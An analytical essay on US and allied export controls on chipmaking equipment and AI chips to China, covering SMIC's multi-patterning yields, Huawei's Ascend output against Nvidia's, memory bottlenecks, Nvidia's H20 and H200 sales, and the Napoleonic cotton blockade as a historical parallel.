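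*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown from the research firm SemiAnalysis, found signs of both double and quadruple patterning in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. SMIC makes the chip on N+3, its third-generation 7-nanometre process. In the transistors, quadruple patterning turns lines 128 nanometres apart into lines 32 nanometres apart. The finest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart, which also takes quadruple patterning. The next two layers have spacings of 38 and 40 nanometres, which double patterning can only just produce, because it halves the spacing of a single exposure and that can't go below 76 nanometres.

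### What the extra steps cost

Each doubling adds deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement, so a wafer spends longer in the fab and the fab needs more equipment for the same output. Errors also carry over from one step to the next. If the coating in step 2 is a nanometre too thick, every wall is too thick by the same amount, and the gaps between the walls alternate between wide and narrow. Ahmad and Wagner measured alternating wire widths of about 21.5 and 24 nanometres in the finest layer.

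Small losses multiply from step to step, just as they do from layer to layer. Suppose that multi-patterning adds 30 steps and each keeps 99 per cent of the chips good. The share that survives all 30 is:

0.99³⁰ ≈ 74 per cent

The fab would have to process about 35 per cent more wafers to get the same number of working chips. If 98 per cent of chips survived each step, 55 per cent would survive them all, and at 99.9 per cent per step, 97 per cent would. Small improvements at each step can therefore greatly increase the number of working chips, which is why yields tend to rise with practice even if the lithography machines stay the same.

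Most of the work that multi-patterning adds is etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers have made the most progress. A Chinese fab can therefore make up for a lithography machine it can't buy by adding steps that it can increasingly do on Chinese equipment.

### From the Kirin 9000s to the Kirin 9030

Immersion machines can mass-produce 7-nanometre chips, as TSMC showed in 2018. Chinese fabs have imported many NXT:1980Di machines, which are accurate enough to make them, according to AI Futures Project.

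Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020. Three years later it released a phone with the Kirin 9000s, a chip SMIC made on its second-generation 7-nanometre process. Two more phone chips were made on that process before Huawei switched to SMIC's N+3 process for the Kirin 9030.

SMIC's N+3 process packs about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million in TSMC's N6 process. Tom's Hardware points out that TSMC uses EUV for several layers of N6, while SMIC has no EUV machines. TSMC introduced N6 around 2020, so by this measure SMIC was about five years behind.

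By other measures it is further behind. The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the best Android phones from three years earlier, and it uses a lot of power. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20 per cent more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. Part of that difference comes from Huawei's designs, but Apple's chips also benefit from TSMC's newer processes.

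SMIC can probably go somewhat further without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's first 5-nanometre process. SMIC would need quadruple patterning on more layers, and moving to this process would take longer and cost more than its last move did. AI Futures Project says SMIC has been trying to make 5-nanometre chips but has apparently not reached a viable yield.

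### Why AI chips are harder than phone chips

An AI chip is much bigger than a phone chip, and a single defect anywhere on it can ruin it. If defects fall at random, the share of good chips is:

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

The Kirin 9030 has an area of about 140 square millimetres. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, contains two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 665 square millimetres each. The Ascend 950, its successor, has two dies of about 400. SMIC and Huawei don't publish their defect densities, so the figures below are only illustrations:

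| Defects per square centimetre | Kirin 9030 (140 mm²) | Ascend 950 die (400 mm²) | Ascend 910C die (665 mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 45% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 14% | 4% |

SMIC could therefore make phone chips profitably on a process that would leave most of its large AI dies defective. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reached this conclusion in March, predicting that low yields would make N+3 unviable for data-centre chips.

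Huawei probably made its dies smaller to lose less silicon to defects. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size or 143 of the 950's. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 21 of the larger dies or 64 of the smaller ones would work, so the smaller dies would provide nearly twice as much usable silicon. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* accepted that smaller dies combined with advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes.

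No reliable public figure exists for Huawei's yield. American Affairs describes SMIC's yields on Huawei's most advanced designs as often low and inconsistent. A Tom's Hardware article that 3DTested reposted estimates that even with a yield below 50 per cent, Huawei would get more than 5 million Ascend dies if SMIC gave it half of its advanced capacity. Spread over a year at SMIC's projected 2026 capacity, that is only about 14 good dies a wafer, so the estimate would hold at a yield under 20 per cent on dies as large as the 910C's.

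### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

The best estimate of Huawei's output comes from Somala and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, they expect Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Each Ascend 950 has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's chips would have roughly 1/25 of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

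Epoch AI's full report estimates the number of chips from the memory that Huawei can get for them:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung memory from a stockpile, or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

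Epoch AI converts both companies' chips into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. At the extremes of the uncertainty ranges, Huawei's share rises to only 6 per cent. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units, which agrees with Epoch AI's unit total. The two figures aren't fully independent, however, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from a press report of how many 950PRs Huawei planned to ship.

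These figures compare the chips' theoretical performance. In practice, Huawei is probably further behind because its software is less mature and leaves more of each chip idle.

ASML's older machines made few of Huawei's AI chips before late 2025. The Decoder reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC by getting around export controls. Each chip uses two dies, so the stockpile would be enough for 1.45 million chips, more than the roughly 1.3 million Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 together. The Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC, so 2026 is the first real test of whether China can make AI chips in quantity with immersion machines.

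SMIC's capacity seems sufficient for Huawei's present needs. The 950s in the table require about 2.1 million dies. Even if only 20 per cent of the dies worked, Huawei would need about 6,200 wafers a month, with about 29 good dies on each. In 2025 SemiAnalysis projected that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own fabs.

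Other analysts think fab capacity is the tighter limit. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls it a more immediate constraint on China than its ability to design chips. Both views could be right. Huawei's phone chips use the same production lines, and smaller designers may have to wait behind Huawei even if it has enough wafers. SemiAnalysis may also have overestimated how quickly SMIC could expand.

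In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies placed right beside the processor. AI chips need it because processors have improved faster than memory and often sit idle waiting for data. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* calls HBM the key bottleneck in China's effort to catch up in advanced AI chips.

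Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The memory maker CXMT plans to expand quickly from a very small base, but Mujtaba reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that it had delayed its version of HBM3 to the second half of 2026. Nvidia was already using HBM3 in 2022.

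AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* is more optimistic about Chinese supply, estimating that China could make about 7 million HBM dies in 2026, enough for some 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. It assumes a 70 per cent yield and eight stacks for each chip. The sum works only if the 7 million are complete stacks:

7 million × 0.7 / 8 ≈ 610,000 chips

If they are single dies, with eight in each stack, they would supply only about 77,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 is between the two and easier to check, since it starts from the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM.

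ASML's machines still matter despite the memory shortage, because CXMT also needs immersion lithography to make its memory dies. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its wafer capacity by 2030. SMIC already seems to have enough machines to make the Ascend chips that Huawei can find memory for, so a ban on new immersion machines could hurt Huawei more by slowing CXMT's expansion than by slowing SMIC's.

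Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to ease. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and by 2028 it may have 11 times as much. By then, weaker chips would be a bigger part of Huawei's problem, and lithography accounts for more of that weakness than it does of the HBM shortage. TSMC's best processes are likely to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

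### Are the older machines good enough?

Fouquet's policy assumes that older machines have limits. In 2024 he said that without EUV, China's chip industry would be 10 to 15 years behind. SMIC does need extra steps for every gain in density, and it may be unable to go much beyond 5 nanometres at a tolerable cost. But his estimate of the gap looks too large for AI chips. Somala and Bye put Huawei about four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and total output, and expect it to stay that far behind until 2030.

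Critics of ASML's sales can reply that much useful AI work doesn't need the best chips. When a language model answers a user, its speed often depends on how quickly the chip can read the model from memory. The Ascend 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second and Nvidia's B300 reads 8. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and the B300 costs $40,000, a buyer gets the same memory speed per dollar from either. At those prices, the B300 still provides about 3.4 times as much raw computing power per dollar.

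Huawei also connects its chips in very large groups to make up for their weakness, and plans systems of 8,192 chips. Such a system uses more power and needs more cables, and messages between distant chips may have to queue. Training a model on these systems is harder than running one. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

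In absolute terms, 880,000 H100s' worth of chips is a lot. The largest AI training cluster of 2024, built by Elon Musk's xAI, had 100,000 H100s. An army would need only a small part of Huawei's output to run models for intelligence or targeting, but a company competing with American labs to train the largest models would need many more chips than it could buy from Huawei.

The generation gap therefore cannot keep capable AI chips out of Chinese military hands, because SMIC can already make enough of them for military use. It has been much more effective at limiting China's total computing power. The MATCH Act's supporters want to do both, but a ban on further sales can help only to limit total computing power, since the machines that made the Ascend 950 are already in China.

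SMIC is also licensing its two latest 7-nanometre processes to Hua Hong's group at the Chinese government's direction, according to Ahmad and Wagner. They think this will weaken any sanction aimed at SMIC alone. The House bill as introduced would cover Hua Hong's plants too.

### How many machines are at stake

The strongest measure under discussion would stop ASML from servicing the machines that Chinese fabs already own. Tom's Hardware notes that this would affect the equipment used to make every advanced chip China currently produces.

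Nobody has published a reliable count of those machines. The 180 or so DUV machines that China imported from 2021 to 2024 are probably only the immersion ones, since its purchases of dry machines alone should exceed that number. IO+'s figure of more than 300 in operation is also too low to include every dry machine. Another common figure, about 1,400 ASML machines, is unconfirmed and plausible only if it includes old and dry machines, and perhaps ASML's measuring equipment.

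Making advanced chips takes surprisingly few immersion machines. Suppose a 7-nanometre wafer needs 60 immersion exposures, and a machine averages 200 exposures an hour around the clock, including downtime. Each machine would then do about 144,000 exposures a month. SMIC's 60,000 wafers a month would need 3.6 million exposures, which 25 machines could handle. The true number could easily be double that, since fabs never keep every machine fully busy, but it would still be a small part of the fleet.

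China could lose many machines before it had to stop making AI chips. If a quarter of 180 immersion machines failed permanently each year, 43 would be left after five years. If half failed each year, only about six would be left. Beijing would have to take machines from fabs that make ordinary chips, and China's carmakers and appliance makers would run short of chips before Huawei did.

### Would the machines fail within a year?

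ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines to stop working within a year without support from ASML and Tokyo Electron. Both companies keep full-time staff in Chinese fabs to calibrate equipment, replace parts and prevent faults.

ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would stop running, since they could pay the local engineers and subcontractors more to stay. For certain jobs, ASML may still send specialists from the Netherlands, who would be harder to replace.

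American toolmakers had to stop servicing China's advanced fabs, yet four years later YMTC was still running and SMIC had developed N+3. This is also evidence against a collapse within a year, but mostly for etching and deposition, where Chinese suppliers could take over. The fabs also kept ASML's support throughout, so nobody has yet seen how an advanced Chinese fab would cope without it.

Fabs would probably prepare as well. TrendForce says that they may stock up on spare parts in advance or look for independent repair companies.

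A machine can also become useless for advanced chips long before it stops working. If its calibration drifts by a few nanometres, it can still print chips for cars, but not the cuts in a quadruple-patterned layer. In the earlier example, if the share of chips that survive each step fell from 99 to 98 per cent, the yield would fall from 74 to 55 per cent. SMIC would lose a quarter of its working chips while all its machines were still running. Most of the early damage from ending service might therefore be lower yield, which outsiders would find hard to measure.

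### The parts that are hardest to replace

The lens is the hardest part to make, since no Chinese company is known to match ZEISS's immersion optics. But lenses seldom wear out. A fab could also take one from another machine, although it would have to realign the optics without ASML's help.

The laser is likely to cause problems sooner. Its gas chamber and optics wear out in normal use and need regular replacement, but RSLaser can't yet supply these parts for immersion machines. Fabs could take lasers from idle machines for a while, but those lasers would wear out too.

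A fab can keep using its current version of ASML's software, but it can't easily adapt it after replacing a sensor or the wafer stage, because ASML keeps the code and much of the calibration data to itself. According to TrendForce, independent repair companies would struggle most to replace precision components, proprietary software and process settings. Pumps, valves, cables and seals should be much easier to get from unauthorised suppliers.

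Washington and its allies would hurt Chinese fabs more by banning deliveries of lasers and other precision parts than by stopping ASML's engineers from working in China. The fabs could replace the engineers' help more easily than they could replace parts such as the lasers that Cymer and Gigaphoton supply.

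## Nvidia's chips in China as a test of the argument

Nvidia's AI chips are the closest available test of Fouquet's argument because the United States cut Chinese buyers off from them and then let them buy again, which it has never done with ASML's immersion machines. Washington banned Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, but Chinese companies then bought almost none. In 2026 they wanted large numbers of the H200, a much better chip, but Beijing let in only a small part of them. Selling a foreign product to China therefore seems to keep China dependent on it only as long as the Chinese government allows it.

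### Huang's version of the argument

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that American companies should keep selling AI chips to China. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In May he told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely" handed China's AI chip market to Huawei, and that Chinese chip companies were doing well "because we've evacuated that market", Global Times reported. In his Antwerp interview the same week, Fouquet asked how long it would take someone in a desert to make a garden if they no longer had access to food.

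Huang's reasoning depends more on software than Fouquet's does. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a free software platform that works only with Nvidia hardware. Most AI tools support CUDA, so a company that switches to Huawei has to rewrite code and retrain engineers. If enough Chinese developers switched, they would fix the faults in Huawei's software, and companies in other countries might then use it too. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

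Like Fouquet, he has a commercial motive. In November 2025, he valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of an earnings call.

### From the A100 to the H20

The controls of October 2022 covered chips that exceeded two limits, one on computing power and one on the speed of their connections to other chips. They stopped Nvidia from selling China its best chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia slowed down the connections and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

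In October 2023 the United States dropped the limit on connection speed and relied on computing power, which ruled out those two chips as well. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the H100's raw computing power but slightly faster memory. This made it poor for training AI models but quite good for running them.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. In July the government said it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 per cent of the revenue in return. Nvidia's accounts and earnings calls show how its Chinese sales changed:

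| Period | Main AI chips Nvidia could sell to China | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2023 | A100 until autumn 2022, then A800 | $5.8 billion, all products |
| Year to January 2024 | A800 and H800 until October 2023 | $10.3 billion, all products |
| Year to January 2025 | H20 | $17.1 billion, all products |
| Quarter to April 2025 | H20 until 9 April | $4.6 billion of H20s |
| Quarter to October 2025 | H20, with a licence | about $50 million of H20s |
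| Quarter to October 2026 | H200, with a licence | $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips |

The first three rows include gaming chips, so they overstate AI sales. Even so, Nvidia's Chinese revenue nearly tripled over two years as controls tightened. This fits Fouquet's point about leaving buyers some hope, but a simpler explanation could also be that the AI boom made everyone buy more. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 to 13 per cent over the same period.

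### The H20's failed return

H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were about 1 per cent of their level just before the ban. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said large orders "never materialized" (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025). She blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips in China were essentially nil and that the company expected no change in the following quarter.

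Both governments contributed to the geopolitical tension over Nvidia's chips. In July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. This was a crude version of Huang's argument. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found the remark insulting. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials then pressed Chinese companies not to buy the chip.

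Chinese officials had tried this before. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that they were advising companies to choose Chinese AI chips over the H20, but Nvidia's sales stayed high until the American ban. As with chipmaking equipment, most companies followed the government's wishes only after Washington showed it might cut them off. The ban made Beijing's policy much easier to enforce, though it probably didn't create it.

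Competition explains such a sudden fall less well, since Chinese chips can't have improved that much in six months. But the H20 was deliberately weakened, and Chinese companies were catching up with it. Industry observers consider Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E broadly comparable to the H20, according to Global Times. In May 2026 Alibaba introduced a successor with three times the 810E's performance.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

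The H200 was a better test than the H20 because it has almost seven times the raw computing power. Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the United States began to review applications individually. Nvidia had to ship the chips from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collected a 25 per cent tariff, before sending them to China. This was probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026).

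This time Beijing was the main obstacle. In July, Chinese officials told some companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, but should give priority to Chinese chips for running models. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. These figures come from *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, published by AsiaOne.

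An H200 computes as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had about two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If the figure is right, Beijing was giving up a lot of computing power to limit its dependence on Nvidia.

The figure of 600,000 chips comes from two anonymous people, and there is some reason to doubt it. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter. That is enough for about 80,000 chips, which is consistent with several companies getting 10,000 each. If the figure is right, most of the chips in Hong Kong must have been missing from the quarter's sales, perhaps because Nvidia still owned them or other companies had bought them first.

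NVIDIA had told investors in August to expect no data-centre computing revenue from China that quarter, so $2.4 billion was more than it had forecast. But it was only about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion that NVIDIA earned from data centres worldwide.

On 17 November Kress, then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed H200s and related chips to China. She gave no reason. Possible causes include Beijing's restrictions and growing anger in Washington over smuggling.

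### Three million graphics cards

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card is slow enough not to need a US licence. The companies plan to use it mainly for running AI models, the work Beijing would most like to reserve for Chinese chips.

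However, the orders overstate what the companies need. Chinese customers have asked for more than six million cards, but Nvidia can make at most three million for the whole world in 2027. It has told some of them to expect only 5 to 10 per cent of their orders, according to Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*. A company that wants 100,000 cards and expects to get a tenth of its order has good reason to ask for a million. If every customer did this, real demand would be about 600,000 cards, worth nearly $7 billion.

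Export controls already allow Nvidia to sell the RTX PRO 5500 in China, although the company blamed "outdated" controls for the shortage (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*). The shortage comes instead from Nvidia's manufacturing capacity at TSMC, much of which Kwon expects the company to use for its newest AI chips.

Chinese buyers quickly changed their minds about an earlier card, the RTX 6000D, which performs about as well as the RTX PRO 5500. In 2025 Chinese companies mostly avoided it because they thought it cost too much. Nvidia later stopped making it, and its price in China doubled. By then, the companies needed more computing power than Chinese suppliers could provide.

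### What the resumed sales say about dependence

Chinese companies were willing to go back to Nvidia, but their government stopped most of them. This is more awkward for Huang and Fouquet than either a free return or a refusal would have been. They could have argued from a free return that sales preserve dependence and that governments can undo most of the damage of a ban by lifting it. If the companies had refused because they preferred Huawei, the ban would have destroyed Nvidia's market, much as Fouquet fears for ASML.

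This weakens the case for selling in order to keep China dependent. Beijing can see the purpose of such a policy, especially when an American minister announces it. The argument also tends to overlook that Beijing could accept some foreign chips where Chinese ones were inadequate and keep the rest of the market for its own suppliers. Its instructions on the H200 did this by allowing the chips for training and favouring Chinese chips for everything else.

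Huang can reply that Beijing was reacting to American behaviour. Washington had banned the H20 without warning, allowed it again three months later and taken a share of the revenue, so Beijing had good reason not to let its AI companies rely on the next licence. On this view, the test shows only that dependence is hard to restore after a ban, and uninterrupted sales might have preserved it. The high sales of 2024 support him. But Beijing advised against buying the H20 that year, which shows that it was already trying to end its dependence. Uninterrupted sales would probably have prolonged that dependence without making it permanent.

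The evidence also suggests that bans reduce demand less than Huang says. Four years after the first controls, Chinese companies are still paying three times the old price for H200s on the unofficial market.

Huawei also gained less from Nvidia's departure than the change in market shares suggests. Suppose that Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power, and Huawei can make 20. If Nvidia supplies the other 80, Huawei has a fifth of the market. If Nvidia leaves, Huawei has the whole legal market but still sells only 20. Huang says in Kwon that Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre chips has practically disappeared. But Huawei can't meet demand, so it would probably have sold nearly every chip it made even if Nvidia had stayed.

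Huawei does benefit in less visible ways, because its customers have to make its software work and it can plan new factories knowing that Beijing will limit foreign competition. These benefits could matter a lot by 2030, when Huawei may be able to make far more chips.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Nvidia's official sales are also a poor measure of how many of its chips Chinese companies use. On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He had not acknowledged this before (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

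Huang gave evasive answers when senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, according to McGuire (2026) in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a range too wide to show much about how well the controls worked.

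Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly created Singaporean company took it over. Three weeks before the takeover, the United States had barred sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. McGuire, citing the New York Times, reports that it still won a large commitment from Alibaba and later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers.

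Huang told the senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting chips there. Investigators have not yet established where Megaspeed's chips went.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips without moving them to China. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). For most of the period since 2022, US rules did not clearly forbid such rentals.

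A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close both routes. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent. Exporters need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Earlier that month, Nvidia reportedly began requiring foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, 2026).

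The H200 still needs case-by-case approval, and Nvidia can't sell its newer Blackwell chips to China at all. The AI Overwatch Act, which Congress may pass together with the MATCH Act, would write the Blackwell restrictions into law for at least 18 months, according to McGuire.

This leakage makes the test less conclusive. Chinese developers who rented or smuggled Nvidia chips kept writing for CUDA, so the ban never forced them to rely completely on Huawei. That may be one reason they were so ready to buy from Nvidia in 2026. If the new rule works, they will have fewer ways to avoid Chinese chips, which will test Huang's warning more rigorously.

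### Chips and machines

A ban on chips takes effect faster than a ban on machines. Companies replace AI chips after about five years, but a lithography machine can run for more than twenty with good servicing. If a company's chips are evenly spread in age, three years without imports would leave it with about 40 per cent of them. A similarly placed fab whose machines last 25 years would still have 88 per cent of them. Chinese AI companies therefore have to choose a supplier again every year or two, and Nvidia's quarterly sales show what they chose. If the MATCH Act passed and Congress later repealed it, it might take many years to see whether the fabs had gone back to ASML.

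ASML also keeps more influence over its customers after a sale than Nvidia does. Fabs depend on ASML to service their machines, whereas an Nvidia chip needs little from Nvidia once it is running, and nobody can easily take CUDA away from developers who already have it. Selling immersion machines to China therefore makes it more dependent than selling it chips does, but also gives Beijing a stronger reason to end that dependence.

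Chips and lithography machines also differ in how much users benefit when others choose the same product. Every developer who writes for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, makes it more useful to the others, and Huawei's software could benefit in the same way if enough developers switched to it. Lithography machines are used by only a few dozen fabs, each of which spends months adjusting its processes to a particular machine, and a fab in Shanghai gains little if one in Dresden uses the same model. A Chinese toolmaker could therefore win over SMIC without persuading the rest of the world, but having SMIC as a customer would help it sell abroad less than a large base of developers would help Huawei.

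The biggest difference is that China already had AI chips when Beijing began to turn Nvidia away. Huawei had introduced its first Ascend chips before it lost access to TSMC, and Alibaba and others were designing their own. Beijing could hold back 600,000 H200s because Chinese companies had alternatives, though these were worse and scarce. China has no such alternative for immersion lithography until Aishengna's machines are proven in a fab. Chinese officials will probably keep allowing ASML's machines in for now and start discouraging companies from buying them once the Chinese ones are good enough, as they did with chips for running models. ASML could then lose much of its Chinese market even without an American ban.

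ASML's sales to China could also affect Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips. Chinese companies still want those chips partly because Huawei can't make enough good ones, and Kwon attributes some of that shortfall to China's limited access to advanced chipmaking machines. If ASML sold China more and better machines, Huawei could eventually make more chips, and Beijing would find it easier to do without Nvidia. So a government that wanted to keep China dependent on American chips would have a reason to reject Fouquet's advice even if it accepted Huang's.

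## What earlier export bans did to the buyer's own industry

Export bans have tended to create new industries in countries that already had most of the necessary skills, a large home market and customers willing to try an imperfect product. In other countries, they have mostly done damage. In immersion lithography, China has the market and, since 2025, willing customers, but its engineers can't yet match foreign lenses and lasers. None of the studies below measures the effect of banning a machine as complex as ASML's, so the older cases are more useful for identifying which conditions matter than for estimating how long China will need to build its own.

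### How scarcity can lead to invention

In 1932 the economist John Hicks suggested that when something becomes scarce and expensive, companies have more reason to invent ways of doing without it. Economists call this induced innovation. *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2014) sets out Daron Acemoglu's later model of when it should happen. In the model, a new machine design is worth more when the goods it makes fetch a higher price and when there is more material for it to work on. A shortage encourages invention by raising the price of the goods, but discourages it by reducing the amount of material.

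An export ban's effect on what inventors work on depends on how easily users can replace the banned input. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which users shift from one input to another when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Inventors mostly work on the input that is still plentiful if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, users can't easily switch, and inventors look for ways to use less of the scarce input.

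Chinese chipmakers can respond to a ban by replacing the banned machine or by finding a way to work without it. A Chinese immersion machine would do the same job as ASML's, so a ban should lead engineers to work on the Chinese one. Multi-patterning is closer to the second response, because it lets SMIC make fine features without EUV.

This explains why a company might try to develop a substitute, but not whether it will succeed. Suppose that development costs *F*, the chance of success is *q*, and the company would earn a profit of *m* on each of *N* machines. It should go ahead if:

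q × m × N > F

A ban on imports raises *N*, because foreign rivals can no longer sell, and probably raises *m* as well. It does little to raise *q*, and lowers it if the ban also covers parts and foreign engineers. A government that wants the machine for security reasons may go ahead even when the calculation is unfavorable.

### French cotton spinning under Napoleon's blockade

The best evidence that losing imports can create a lasting industry comes from the Napoleonic Wars. In late 1806 Napoleon barred British goods from the European continent. Smugglers still brought them in, but mostly through southern Europe, so British yarn became much harder to get in northern France than in the south. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015) used this difference to study mechanised cotton spinning.

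She worked out the cheapest practical route from London to each French department, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. The average route length, measured this way, rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. She then compared spinning capacity in 88 departments in 1803 and 1812. Across the empire, capacity rose from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million, and it grew most where the route to London had lengthened most. Some departments near the Spanish border lost capacity. The wool and leather industries, which traded less with Britain, showed no such pattern, so the war in general is unlikely to explain the growth in spinning.

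The effect outlasted the blockade. Each spindle the blockade had added to a department by 1812 led to two or three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. The published version, *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), also reports higher industrial output per person in the departments that gained more spindles, though only until the second half of the century. France was a net importer of cotton goods before the wars and became a net exporter afterwards.

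A comparison of regions can't show how much the whole country would have spun without the blockade, since some of the north's growth may have come at the south's expense. The long-run estimates are also less certain than the short-run ones, because the route to London is a fairly weak predictor of capacity in 1812. French tariffs also kept out some British goods after the war.

Until 1843, Britain banned the export of spinning machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. The French government paid spies and British mechanics to get around the ban, and French engineers had the blueprints. Yet in 1790 France had only about 900 spinning jennies, against 18,000 in Britain. French spinners expanded quickly only when cheap British yarn disappeared, while the machinery ban was still in force.

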